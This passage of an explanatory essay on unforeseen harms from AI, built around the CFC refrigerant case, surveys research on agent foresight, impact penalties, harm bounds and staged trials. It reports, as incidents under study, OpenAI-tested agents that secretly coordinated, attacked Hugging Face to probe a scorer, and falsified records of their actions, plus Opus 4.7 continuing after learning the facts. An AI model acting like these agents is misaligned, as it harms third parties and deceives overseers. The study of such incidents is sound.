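Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though it says the distinction is not perfectly sharp. This judgement fits the research model well, since accurate information about internet access would probably have prevented most of the harm. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model obtained accurate information itself and did not stop. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it published the account.

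### The attack on Hugging Face

METR had more independence in its investigation of a larger incident, though OpenAI could still redact non-public information. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, also co-wrote the ELK report. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

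Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, and they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had used the intended method. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents' false belief explains why they thought the attack would be useful, but it doesn't show whether they thought they were allowed to do it. METR found agents whose reasoning shows that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. At least one other agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Mythos 5 falsely believed that there would be no real victims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no similar excuse, so for those that wrote down that the attack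 was out of scope, misalignment is the better label even in a fairly ordinary sense of "knowingly".

The agents also studied ways to falsify the records of what they had done. Christiano once argued that an AI's secrecy shows it knows that people don't want it to succeed. Here, the agents wanted to deceive a scorer that they expected to disqualify them, so their secrecy shows that they knew they were cheating, but not what damage they expected Hugging Face to suffer.

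The 700 agents did not all know the same things. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer. It gave assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of their assignments. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. An agent could have contributed to a plan like this while knowing little about the rest of it. An investigator might then find that the message board as a whole contained a clear account of what was going on, although some of the agents that carried out the work had never read it.

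The records also have gaps. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, but it lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified the record of its actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI limited how much of the original reasoning METR could publish, so outside readers must rely on METR's paraphrases for some of it.

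Even a complete transcript would contain only the reasoning that an agent wrote down. An agent's statement that the attack is out of scope is strong evidence that it knew. If it writes nothing about scope, it may never have considered the question, or it may have represented the answer internally without writing it down. To tell these two cases apart, investigators would need something like a reliable probe or a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

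## Do unforeseen harms become rarer as AI systems improve?

Unforeseen harms would matter less to alignment research if better AI systems rarely caused them. Shah and colleagues make a similar argument in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan. They leave mistakes out of scope because they think AI systems are much less likely to cause severe harm by mistake than through misuse or misalignment. By severe harm, they mean incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity.

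They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk of mistakes because a mistake involves no adversary. They expect it to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. They say these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they admit this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar. They add that where people already have to defend themselves against attackers, the same defences should also stop honest mistakes.

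Shah and colleagues name four ways to reduce the risk further. The main one is to make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. People can also keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A third remedy is a "shield", a system that verifies each action is safe before the AI carries it out. A shield helped keep data centres within their safe operating range when an AI controlled their cooling. Finally, developers can deploy a system in stages, as they have done with self-driving cars, and raise the stakes as they find and fix problems.

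The plan makes two exceptions. Armed forces might deploy AI despite the risk of mistakes because they are competing with each other, and an AI doing new scientific research might develop a harmful technology without realising it. The refrigerant falls under the second exception, so the general argument was not meant to dismiss it.

It is also a hard case for the four remedies. A shield needs a definition of "safe", and in 1930 that definition would have been based on whether the gas burned or poisoned people, so dichlorodifluoromethane would have passed. Nobody thought of household refrigerators as extreme-stakes. A trial in a thousand kitchens would have gone well, because the molecules take decades to do their damage. Better reasoning might have been enough for the 1973 system to foresee the harm, but not for the 1930 one.

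### Many fast copies

The good record of safety engineering comes from people who work at human speed and don't all make the same mistakes. AI systems may differ in both respects. They can act faster and far more often, a single action may affect more people, and thousands of copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge. Shah and colleagues themselves say in a footnote that just automating current human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results beyond anything humans accomplish.

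Speed is a particular problem because safety engineers learn much from accidents. More than forty years passed between the first sale of Midgley's gas and Rowland and Molina's prediction, and governments still had time to act. In their plan, Shah and colleagues warn that if AI automates research, people may have very little time to notice problems and react. They also write that nobody can wait to see severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. Both points weaken the case for relying on the human record, since much of that record comes from noticing failures and correcting them.

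A defender can reply that developers control all these differences. They can cap the number of actions, slow them down, restrict what each copy can act on, or give some of the work to a different model with different gaps. This reply is strong because none of these measures requires anyone to foresee the particular harm. But speed and volume are a large part of what customers pay for, and a developer may have little control over what others do with a product, as when manufacturers put CFCs into aerosol cans.

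Some arithmetic shows how much the limits matter. If each action has a chance *p* of doing severe harm, and the actions are independent, then the chance that *n* actions do severe harm at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The figures below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *p* for severe harm.

| Number of actions | Chance of harm per action | Expected number of harms | Chance of at least one |
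|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

In the second row, each action is half as likely to cause severe harm as in the first, but the system takes ten times as many actions, so the overall chance of severe harm is about four times as great. To keep the overall chance the same, the chance per action has to fall tenfold. If each harm also becomes twice as large because the system has more reach, the chance per action has to fall twentyfold to keep the expected damage the same. Better foresight therefore reduces expected damage only if it lowers the chance per action by more than the combined increase in the number of actions and the size of each harm.

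Copies of one model do not make mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a certain gap in its knowledge, and that if it does, each of 1,000 copies will cause one harm. There is then a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 harms. The expected number of harms is still 0.1, as it would be if each copy had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. When mistakes are independent, people can learn from the first and fix the model before most of the others happen. If the copies all act in the same week, there may be no time to fix anything, and people will have learned little about the gap from a long period without harm beforehand.

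AI models can be tested on the same decision many more times than people can. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a harm, because (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A company can run that many trials on a model with no memory of the earlier ones, which it could not do with an engineer. However, trials detect only harms that appear before they end, so 30,000 month-long trials of CFCs as refrigerants would have missed the damage to the ozone layer.

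### Harder tasks

A more capable system also attempts different things. An AI that can only choose among known coolants will not invent a new one, but one that is better at chemistry might invent several a week. Unforeseen harms can therefore become more common even if the system gets better at predicting the effects of every kind of action, because it takes more of the actions whose effects are hard to predict.

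Suppose that familiar actions do severe harm once in 100,000 times and unfamiliar ones once in 1,000. A weak system that takes unfamiliar actions 1% of the time does harm about 2 times in 100,000. A stronger one halves both risks, but people now trust it with unfamiliar work 20% of the time:

0.8 × 0.000005 + 0.2 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0001, or about 10 in 100,000.

The stronger system's average action is five times as dangerous as the weaker system's. An evaluation that gave both systems the same tasks would show only that the stronger one was half as dangerous on those tasks. Developers could avoid the added danger by keeping the stronger system on familiar work, but they would give up many of the inventions they built it for.

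Better AI might also shorten the time between approving an action and discovering that it does harm, even when it doesn't prevent the approval. This could have helped a lot with CFCs. Demand was doubling about every seven years, so if an AI had made Rowland and Molina's connection seven years earlier, the industry would have been about half the size. Shah and colleagues expect to hand more safety work to AI if progress speeds up, and checking old approvals against new findings would be a natural part of that work.

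### Inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how the errors of AI models change as the models get larger and the tasks get harder. They wanted to know whether a model that fails keeps doing the same wrong thing or does something different each time. In most of their tests they gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

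error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always says 10 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same error, but its average answer is right, so its incoherence is 1. (For multiple-choice questions the researchers used a version of the formula that works on probabilities. For programming tasks they compared which unit tests the code passed on each attempt.)

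The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all well behind the best current systems. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which partly explains this. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer half were also more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

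In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and improved fastest on the hardest. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

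This does not by itself predict more unforeseen harm, because inconsistency is different from a lack of foresight. If the chemists asked the 1930 system thirty times whether the gas would thin the ozone layer, it would say no every time. Its error would be all bias and no variance. Hägele and colleagues treat that kind of error as a sign of systematic misalignment, meaning consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but the system was only ignorant of some chemistry. A model could also behave very inconsistently without any failure of prediction, if it correctly predicted a harm on every attempt and went ahead on half of them.

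The distinction also affects what people can do about a mistake. Suppose the 1973 system connects chlorine with ozone loss in one attempt out of ten. If the chemists ask it thirty times, the chance that at least one answer contains the warning is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The 1930 system would not produce the warning however many times they asked.

But the chemists would have to read the unusual answers instead of averaging them. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging with o4-mini on science questions and found that combining *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged. Averaging works well when errors scatter around the truth. In the 1973 case, about 27 of the 30 answers would be that the gas is safe, and the average would hide the three that were right. The researchers also point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the real world, which usually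 can't be reset, but the chemists can collect as many forecasts as they like before they approve anything.

Critics have objected to the study's main measure. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a blog post, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error comes from variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it rarely errs. A rising share of inconsistent errors therefore doesn't mean more accidents. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another post, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes. The study also found that total error fell as the models grew, which is more useful for judging how often harm occurs. That result supports DeepMind's expectation that capability reduces mistakes, at least on questions with known answers.

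### Predicting the side effects of an action

There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents foresee the side effects of their actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave seven models partial recordings of agents doing digital tasks and simulated household chores, along with the agent's next action. Each model had to predict whether that action, or a later one, would be unsafe, and which rule it would break. The forecasts ran up to six actions ahead for the digital tasks and three for the chores.

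The models often had good overall accuracy but missed many dangerous actions. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the dangerous ones. For several models, the share of dangerous actions they caught dropped sharply after the first step, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. *WMLLM* (2026) similarly summarises earlier benchmarks as showing good prediction over short horizons but limited reliability over long ones.

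The test is harder than the chemists' problem because, to judge an action five steps ahead, a model has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime. It might understand every danger and still get the answer wrong. But the test is also easier in one respect, since the dangers were violations of existing written safety rules, which the models could read in one version of the test, whereas nobody in 1930 had a rule about chlorine in the stratosphere.

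Stronger models also did not always foresee more dangers. Zhao and colleagues found that some models with lower overall accuracy were more consistent at catching dangers several steps ahead, while some with higher accuracy missed more of them.

They then tested whether forecasts made agents safer. In one arrangement, the agent could ask for a forecast. Agents often didn't, and GPT-5.6-Terra never asked during the household chores. In a stricter arrangement, a forecast of danger blocked the action and the agent had to propose another. The table compares the stricter arrangement with no forecasts. The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the last is the share of chores that an agent verifiably completed safely.

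| Agent | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Chores completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The veto improved safety for all four agents on the digital tasks, though it used more than six times as much text. On the chores, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly benefited.

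Even the improvement on the digital tasks may be due less to foresight than it seems. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the forecasts with irrelevant text, using Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real forecasts, while the completion score was 10.5 points lower. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, but an agent that gets very little done has few chances to break a rule. They also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment to see its real effect. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with the model's own forecasts, so accurate knowledge of the next step did not stop the agent from breaking rules later.

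Predicting what other people will do appears to be a separate difficulty. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. An agent planned its moves using a language model to simulate the game, and the researchers then replayed the plans in the real game. When the model was not given the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful in the simulation than they turned out to be. Using the model to choose among possible moves helped mainly when it was told what the others would do. The ozone loss also depended on what other people did, since a forecast that covered only refrigerators would have missed most of the later demand for CFCs.

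Training can improve an AI system's foresight. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's commands then predicted results more accurately while working on its own tasks. In one task, it had to fix a mail server. Before the training, it wrongly predicted that changing the routing settings would work, and it kept trying until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking the routing, so it changed a different setting. The model was predicting whether its fix would work, and an agent can become very good at that without getting any better at predicting what else the fix will do.

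Another benchmark, from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), counts side effects directly but doesn't measure whether the agent foresaw them. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and a program checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorised. The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks where the request was ambiguous, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. An agent that picks one and sends it probably predicts the immediate effect well, but it makes the mistake of guessing which email the user meant.

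The benchmark includes three pairs of larger and smaller models from the same company:

| Larger and smaller model | Runs with an unauthorised change | Runs that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 7.5% and 17.4% | 88.1% and 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5% and 12.4% | 85.6% and 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% and 12.4% | 87.6% and 92.0% |

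The larger model was much safer in two of the pairs. In the third it was slightly worse, but the difference was only two tasks, and each model attempted each task once. In all three pairs the larger model also achieved the goal less often, so it may have been more cautious rather than better at foreseeing what its actions would do.

Even if the difference between the two GPT models held up in ordinary use, heavier use could cancel it. GPT-5.4 would make as many unauthorised changes as GPT-5.4-mini once it handled 2.3 times as many tasks. Limiting what an agent does can reduce unauthorised changes by about as much as switching from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.4. On 115 of the tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, compared with the 57% difference between the two GPT models. The policy also reduced the share of tasks in which the agents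 achieved the goal, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

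## Ways to approve or refuse actions whose consequences are not fully known

Asking for confirmation protects people only from effects that somebody thinks to mention, so chemists approving a refrigerant also need a way to deal with the rest. They could ask the system how much it has left unchecked, or refuse the gas if any credible theory implies that it might do harm. They could also favour gases that have very little effect on their surroundings, or sell a small amount first and watch what happens.

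None of these methods works equally well for all four systems. The predictor forecasts the ozone loss, but its reporter outputs that none will occur. The sun-cream planner favours ozone-destroying compounds without forecasting anything. The 1973 system has the facts but never connects them, and the 1930 system lacks the facts.

### Asking how much is left unchecked

A system that can't predict what a gas will do may still represent its own uncertainty. In the main test case that Christiano and colleagues use for ELK, the predictor works with probabilities. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the diamond being in the vault and 0.4 to its being in a robber's pack, that uncertainty is part of what the predictor has inferred, and an honest reporter should report it. A solution to ELK should therefore reveal any uncertainty the model represents.

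Being unsure about a question is different from never having considered it. If the chemists ask the 1930 system about ozone, it may confidently answer that the gas is harmless, because nothing in its model connects the gas to ozone. But if they ask how much of the leaked gas it can account for after a year, and it answers 2%, they have a reason to find out where the other 98% goes before they make the gas in large quantities.

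The 1973 system could help more, because asking it about the missing gas might lead it to make the connection. It could also list the questions it never examined, but only if it keeps a record of them, and training on refrigerator forecasts gives it no reason to keep one. The sun-cream planner has no forecast to be unsure about. The chemists need an honest reporter for the predictor that foresees the loss more than they need a measure of its doubt.

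A statement of doubt is most useful when it varies from case to case. Suppose that 5 of 100 new gases will each do 100 units of damage, that every new gas brings 10 units of benefit, and that an older gas is worth 4 units. A model that gives each new gas a 5% chance of doing harm is right on average. The older gas is the better choice only if that chance is above 6%, so the chemists approve all 100 new gases, for a total value of 100 × 10 − 5 × 100 = 500 units.

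A better model assigns 80 of the gases a 1% chance of being harmful and the other 20 a 21% chance, so the expected number of harmful gases is still 5. The chemists approve the 80, which are worth 80 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = 720, and use the older gas instead of the other 20, which adds 80. The total is 800, although the better model provides no more information than the first about what the harm would be.

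The behavior of Claude Mythos 5, and of the agents that seldom asked Zhao and colleagues' system for a forecast, suggests that current models don't reliably act on this kind of doubt. But neither case measures how well a model judges its own reliability, since an agent might detect its own uncertainty and still not act on it.

For a more direct test, researchers could train a model only on what people knew by some past date, ask it which new products it was least able to say were safe, and compare its answers with the harms people discovered later. They would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data. They also couldn't count harms that nobody has discovered yet, so the model might look overcautious about a product that is in fact dangerous.

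### Refusing when a credible theory predicts harm

A system with several theories about the world can refuse an action because of a theory that it thinks is probably false. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Each theory's weight depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted the data since. Each theory also implies a probability that a proposed action will do harm.

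Suppose the chemists have two theories about a new coolant. One has a weight of 0.99 and predicts no harm. The other has a weight of 0.01 and predicts harm half the time. The average risk is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

This coolant's average risk is 0.5%, so chemists who refuse anything above 0.1% will refuse it, even though they are 99% sure it is harmless, while chemists with a limit of 1% will approve it. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is 50%, a hundred times the average.

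Bengio and colleagues want a bound on the real risk, so they use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still credible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The second theory about the coolant has 0.01 of the combined weight, so it stays if α is 0.01 or less. In that case, the cautious estimate is 50%, and the chemists refuse the coolant under either limit.

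Their main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step:

real probability of harm ≤ highest probability given by any theory in the set,

as long as α is less than δ times the weight that the true theory had at the start. If the true theory started with a weight of 0.01 and the chemists want the bound to hold with 95% probability, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.0005. The result works because the true theory produced the data. It may lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting weight is at most δ. A small enough α will therefore usually keep it in the set.

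Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a single unchanging source. With enough data, it is then safe to rely on the one theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. However, they don't say how much data is enough, and they consider the independence assumption unrealistic.

Both results assume that the true theory had some weight at the start. If neither of the chemists' theories connects the coolant with ozone, both give ozone loss a probability of zero, so the coolant passes however low the limit is. The method doesn't cover the 1930 system if its theories contain only the chemistry of the time.

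In principle, the method covers the 1973 system, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would already have calculated the 66% chance of ozone loss. A real system that only approximates the calculation could miss it again. The method also covers the predictor that foresees the loss, as long as the check uses the predictor's own forecast and not the reporter's denial. Obtaining that forecast may require a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

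Bengio and colleagues consider a problem much like that of the photograph taped to the SmartVault's camera. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two, so a small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as a harm, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. But if an attempt succeeds, the false records become evidence against the first theory, even though it is correct.

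They tested the method in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and gets a reward. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game, so the agent has to avoid some of the options with the highest rewards. The agent starts with 1,024 hypotheses about how the rewards work and treats them as equally likely. Over 10,000 games, a check with α close to zero prevented most explosions, but it also refused almost every action, so the agent got little reward. With α close to 1, the check rarely refused anything and usually underestimated the risk of dangerous options. Values in between did about as well as using the average risk.

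For the bound to hold with 95% probability in this game, α would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005, which is extremely cautious. The game was also easy in one important way, because the truth was always among the agent's 1,024 possibilities. Yet even a check that was given the truth allowed frequent explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

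The check can also fail if the agent proposing actions learns to find loopholes in the risk estimate, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. The sun-cream planner could find such a loophole without predicting anything, because a check that contains no theory about ozone would approve the compounds the planner favours.

### Pessimism about events nobody has described

An agent can deal with missing theories by starting with far more of them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an ideal agent that might consider, for example, every world that a computer program could simulate. It takes the most probable worlds until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total, then picks the plan whose worst result in any of those worlds is best. It hands the decision to a mentor, who may be human, if the mentor seems likely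 to do much better or if every plan has a worst result of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody told it to avoid that event. The event could be, for example, the first release of a thousand tonnes of a gas containing chlorine and fluorine. The agent considers many possible worlds, including a twin of the real one that is identical until the release, after which the agent's reward is zero forever. Nobody has yet released the gas, so no evidence can favour either world, and a twin that started with a hundredth of the real world's weight still has a hundredth. As long as β is high enough to include the twin, the worst result of the release is zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

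The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the real world's starting weight and *c* is the twin's weight as a fraction of it. If *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, the agent needs a β of 0.99995 for this probability to be at least 95%. The result requires the real world to be among those that the agent considers. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's theories to recognise when it happens.

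In theory, this covers even the 1930 system. The agent doesn't need to know how chlorine destroys ozone, because it treats any sufficiently simple new event as possibly disastrous. But the theorem allows the mentor to cause the event. If a pessimistic agent had asked Midgley whether to release the gas, he would presumably have said yes. The reward would not have fallen to zero after the release, so the agent would have ruled out that twin. Reaching the first million tonnes might count as a new event and make the agent ask again, but a mentor who knew only the chemistry of 1930 would probably have given the same answer.

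Cohen and Hutter's theorem also applies to good events, such as the first use of a vaccine, because it shows that the agent will probably see no use in causing any unprecedented event that is simple enough. In response to the worry about excessive caution, they show that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. They also argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 could exploit patterns that people have overlooked but that are 99% certain to be real.

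These results apply to the long run and set no limit on how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is practical only with a very simple set of theories. A simple set contains fewer harmful twins, so making the agent practical may remove the protection the large set was meant to provide.

### Penalising large changes

Another approach is to avoid actions that change a lot, without deciding which changes are bad. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, were concerned with designers who give an AI slightly the wrong goal and want to correct it before the AI does permanent damage. In their method, attainable utility preservation, an action loses points according to how much it changes the AI's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

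penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|

score = reward − λ × penalty / Σ *Q*ᵢ(do nothing).

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the AI could do at goal *i* from then on, and λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose the other goals are growing wheat, fishing and building houses, and the AI could achieve 10 on each if it did nothing. A new refrigerant has a reward of 1, but the ozone loss would reduce the three figures to 6, 7 and 8. The penalty is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so with λ at 1 the score is 1 − 9/30 = 0.70. An older refrigerant has a reward of 0.8 and a penalty of 1, so its score is about 0.77. The AI therefore chooses the older one, without needing to be told that people care about ozone.

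But those figures assume that the AI predicts the ozone loss. If it doesn't, the new gas might also have a penalty of 1 and a score of about 0.97, so the AI would choose it. The method therefore covers the predictor that foresees the loss, if the penalty uses its forecast. It doesn't cover the 1930 system or a sun-cream planner whose predictor models only refrigerators. It covers the 1973 system only if calculating the penalty leads the system to connect its facts.

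Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. They generated the other goals at random, and five of them were enough to prevent the damage. This suggests that actions that damage one goal tend to affect many others.

The simplest version of the method failed in a world where a switch turns the agent off after two steps unless the agent disables it. The formula compares disabling the switch now with waiting for one step. The agent could still disable the switch after waiting, so the two options look almost the same, and the penalty is only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being turned off would give a penalty of 250 at the experiment's settings. The researchers' remedy was to simulate both options further ahead, for nine steps. Detecting the harm from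 a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer might take fifty years of simulation, and the simulation would have to include ozone.

Wei Dai objected in 2018 to a simpler version of this idea, that an AI should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understand their own values. He said that whether an action is reversible also depends on what one values. Nobody can undo every consequence of an action, so people call it reversible if they can undo its effect on the things that matter. If the AI has only a little doubt about what matters, it can avoid anything that would be irreversible under any of the likely possibilities. If it has very little idea, almost any action might be irreversible in some important way.

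A defender of attainable utility preservation replied that the method assumes almost nothing about what people value, yet gives a sensible measure of impact even when the other goals it uses are random. He expected it to miss some subtle losses but thought they would be negligible, because they would come from objectively mild actions or would have happened anyway.

Another critic described a robot that can save time by kicking over a bucket of water. This hardly matters if the water is ordinary, but it does if the water has sentimental value to someone. The physical change is the same in both cases, so a measure that ignores values gives both the same penalty. Designers could give some goals more weight than others, or reduce the whole penalty when the robot is on its way to put out a fire. But to choose those weights well, they have to know something about what people value.

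Dai's objection is strongest for losses like the bucket, which affect one person and little else. Ozone loss would affect farming, fishing and many other activities, so an AI that predicted it would find an effect on almost any varied set of goals. However, CFCs also count against the defender's idea that mild actions do only negligible damage. Filling one refrigerator with them seems mild, but doing it millions of times caused the harm.

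People can also prefer reversible actions without using a formula. An essay for altruists, *reversibility choose the action that can be undone*, recommends this as preparation for bad consequences that nobody anticipates. It calls an action reversible if all its consequences can be undone in a finite time. Hardly any action has consequences that can all be undone, and the finite time limit is too easy to meet. Even releasing CFCs would meet it, because they eventually break down. If the average molecule lasts 100 years, about 61% of the gas released in a given year is still in the air 50 years later.

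A narrower rule would have been more useful in 1930. The chemists knew that the gas was very unreactive, and they could have asked how to remove it from the air if it proved harmful. They could have seen that nobody had an answer, even without knowing about chlorine chemistry. This rule could help with all four systems, but only if somebody asks the question and is willing to give up a useful gas when there is no answer.

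### Learning how cautious to be

Turner and colleagues leave it to designers to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically. They replace the other goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and penalise an action by how much its scores differ from those of a safe default. After each action, people or another system measure the harm as a number ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system updates λ:

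new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α),

where α is now the average rate of harm that people are prepared to accept and η controls the size of each adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, an action that does the full harm of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm can't stay above α in the long run. They assume that the default action does no harm and that a high enough λ makes the system always choose it. Since λ responds to harm that has happened, this works for harms that nobody predicted, and in principle for any of the four systems.

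But somebody has to see the harm. If news of it can arrive up to *D* actions late, the proven limit on the average harm rises by *D*/*n* after *n* actions. To reduce this increase to 1%, the system must take 100 times as many actions as it takes during the delay. If it acts at a steady rate and harm takes fifty years to appear, that means 5,000 years. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over many actions. The system would learn caution from its first catastrophe only after it had happened, which is too late.

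### Starting small

A trial makes it possible to learn from harm before it becomes large. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a new product will cause a loss of 1,000 if everyone uses it. The expected loss from a full release is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Now suppose that the manufacturer first sells it at 1% of full scale, that any damage is in proportion, and that a harmful product reveals itself during the trial 80% of the time. The expected loss falls to

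0.001 × (10 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 0.21.

If the harm appears only after the trial has ended, the expected loss is 0.001 × (10 + 1,000) = 1.01. In that case, the trial itself causes a little damage and gives everyone false confidence.

A second trial at 10% of full scale may or may not help. The table assumes that the manufacturer stops as soon as anyone detects harm.

| Way of releasing the product | Expected loss |
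|---|---|
| Full release at once | 1.00 |
| One trial, detects harm 80% of the time | 0.21 |
| Two trials, each with a separate 80% chance | 0.07 |
| Two trials that miss the same harms | 0.23 |
| One trial, harm appears only later | 1.01 |

The second trial cuts the loss by two-thirds if it has an independent chance of detecting what the first one missed. If it measures the same things as the first, it causes more damage and provides no new information. For refrigerants, a second round of kitchen tests would have been much less useful than one set of measurements high in the atmosphere.

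In this example, a trial reduces the expected loss whenever its chance of detecting the harm is greater than its share of full scale. A 1% trial needs only a detection rate above 1%, so trials are often worthwhile even when people have little idea what to look for. They also don't require a forecast, so they can help with the 1930 system as well as the others.

A small trial is a reliable test only if the damage is in proportion to its scale. A mirror-image organism that escapes from a small trial might spread and do as much damage as a full release. Other products are dangerous only above some threshold, so a small trial would show nothing. The harm from CFCs was delayed, so a trial would have helped only if somebody had also measured the gas building up in the air.

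### What refusal costs

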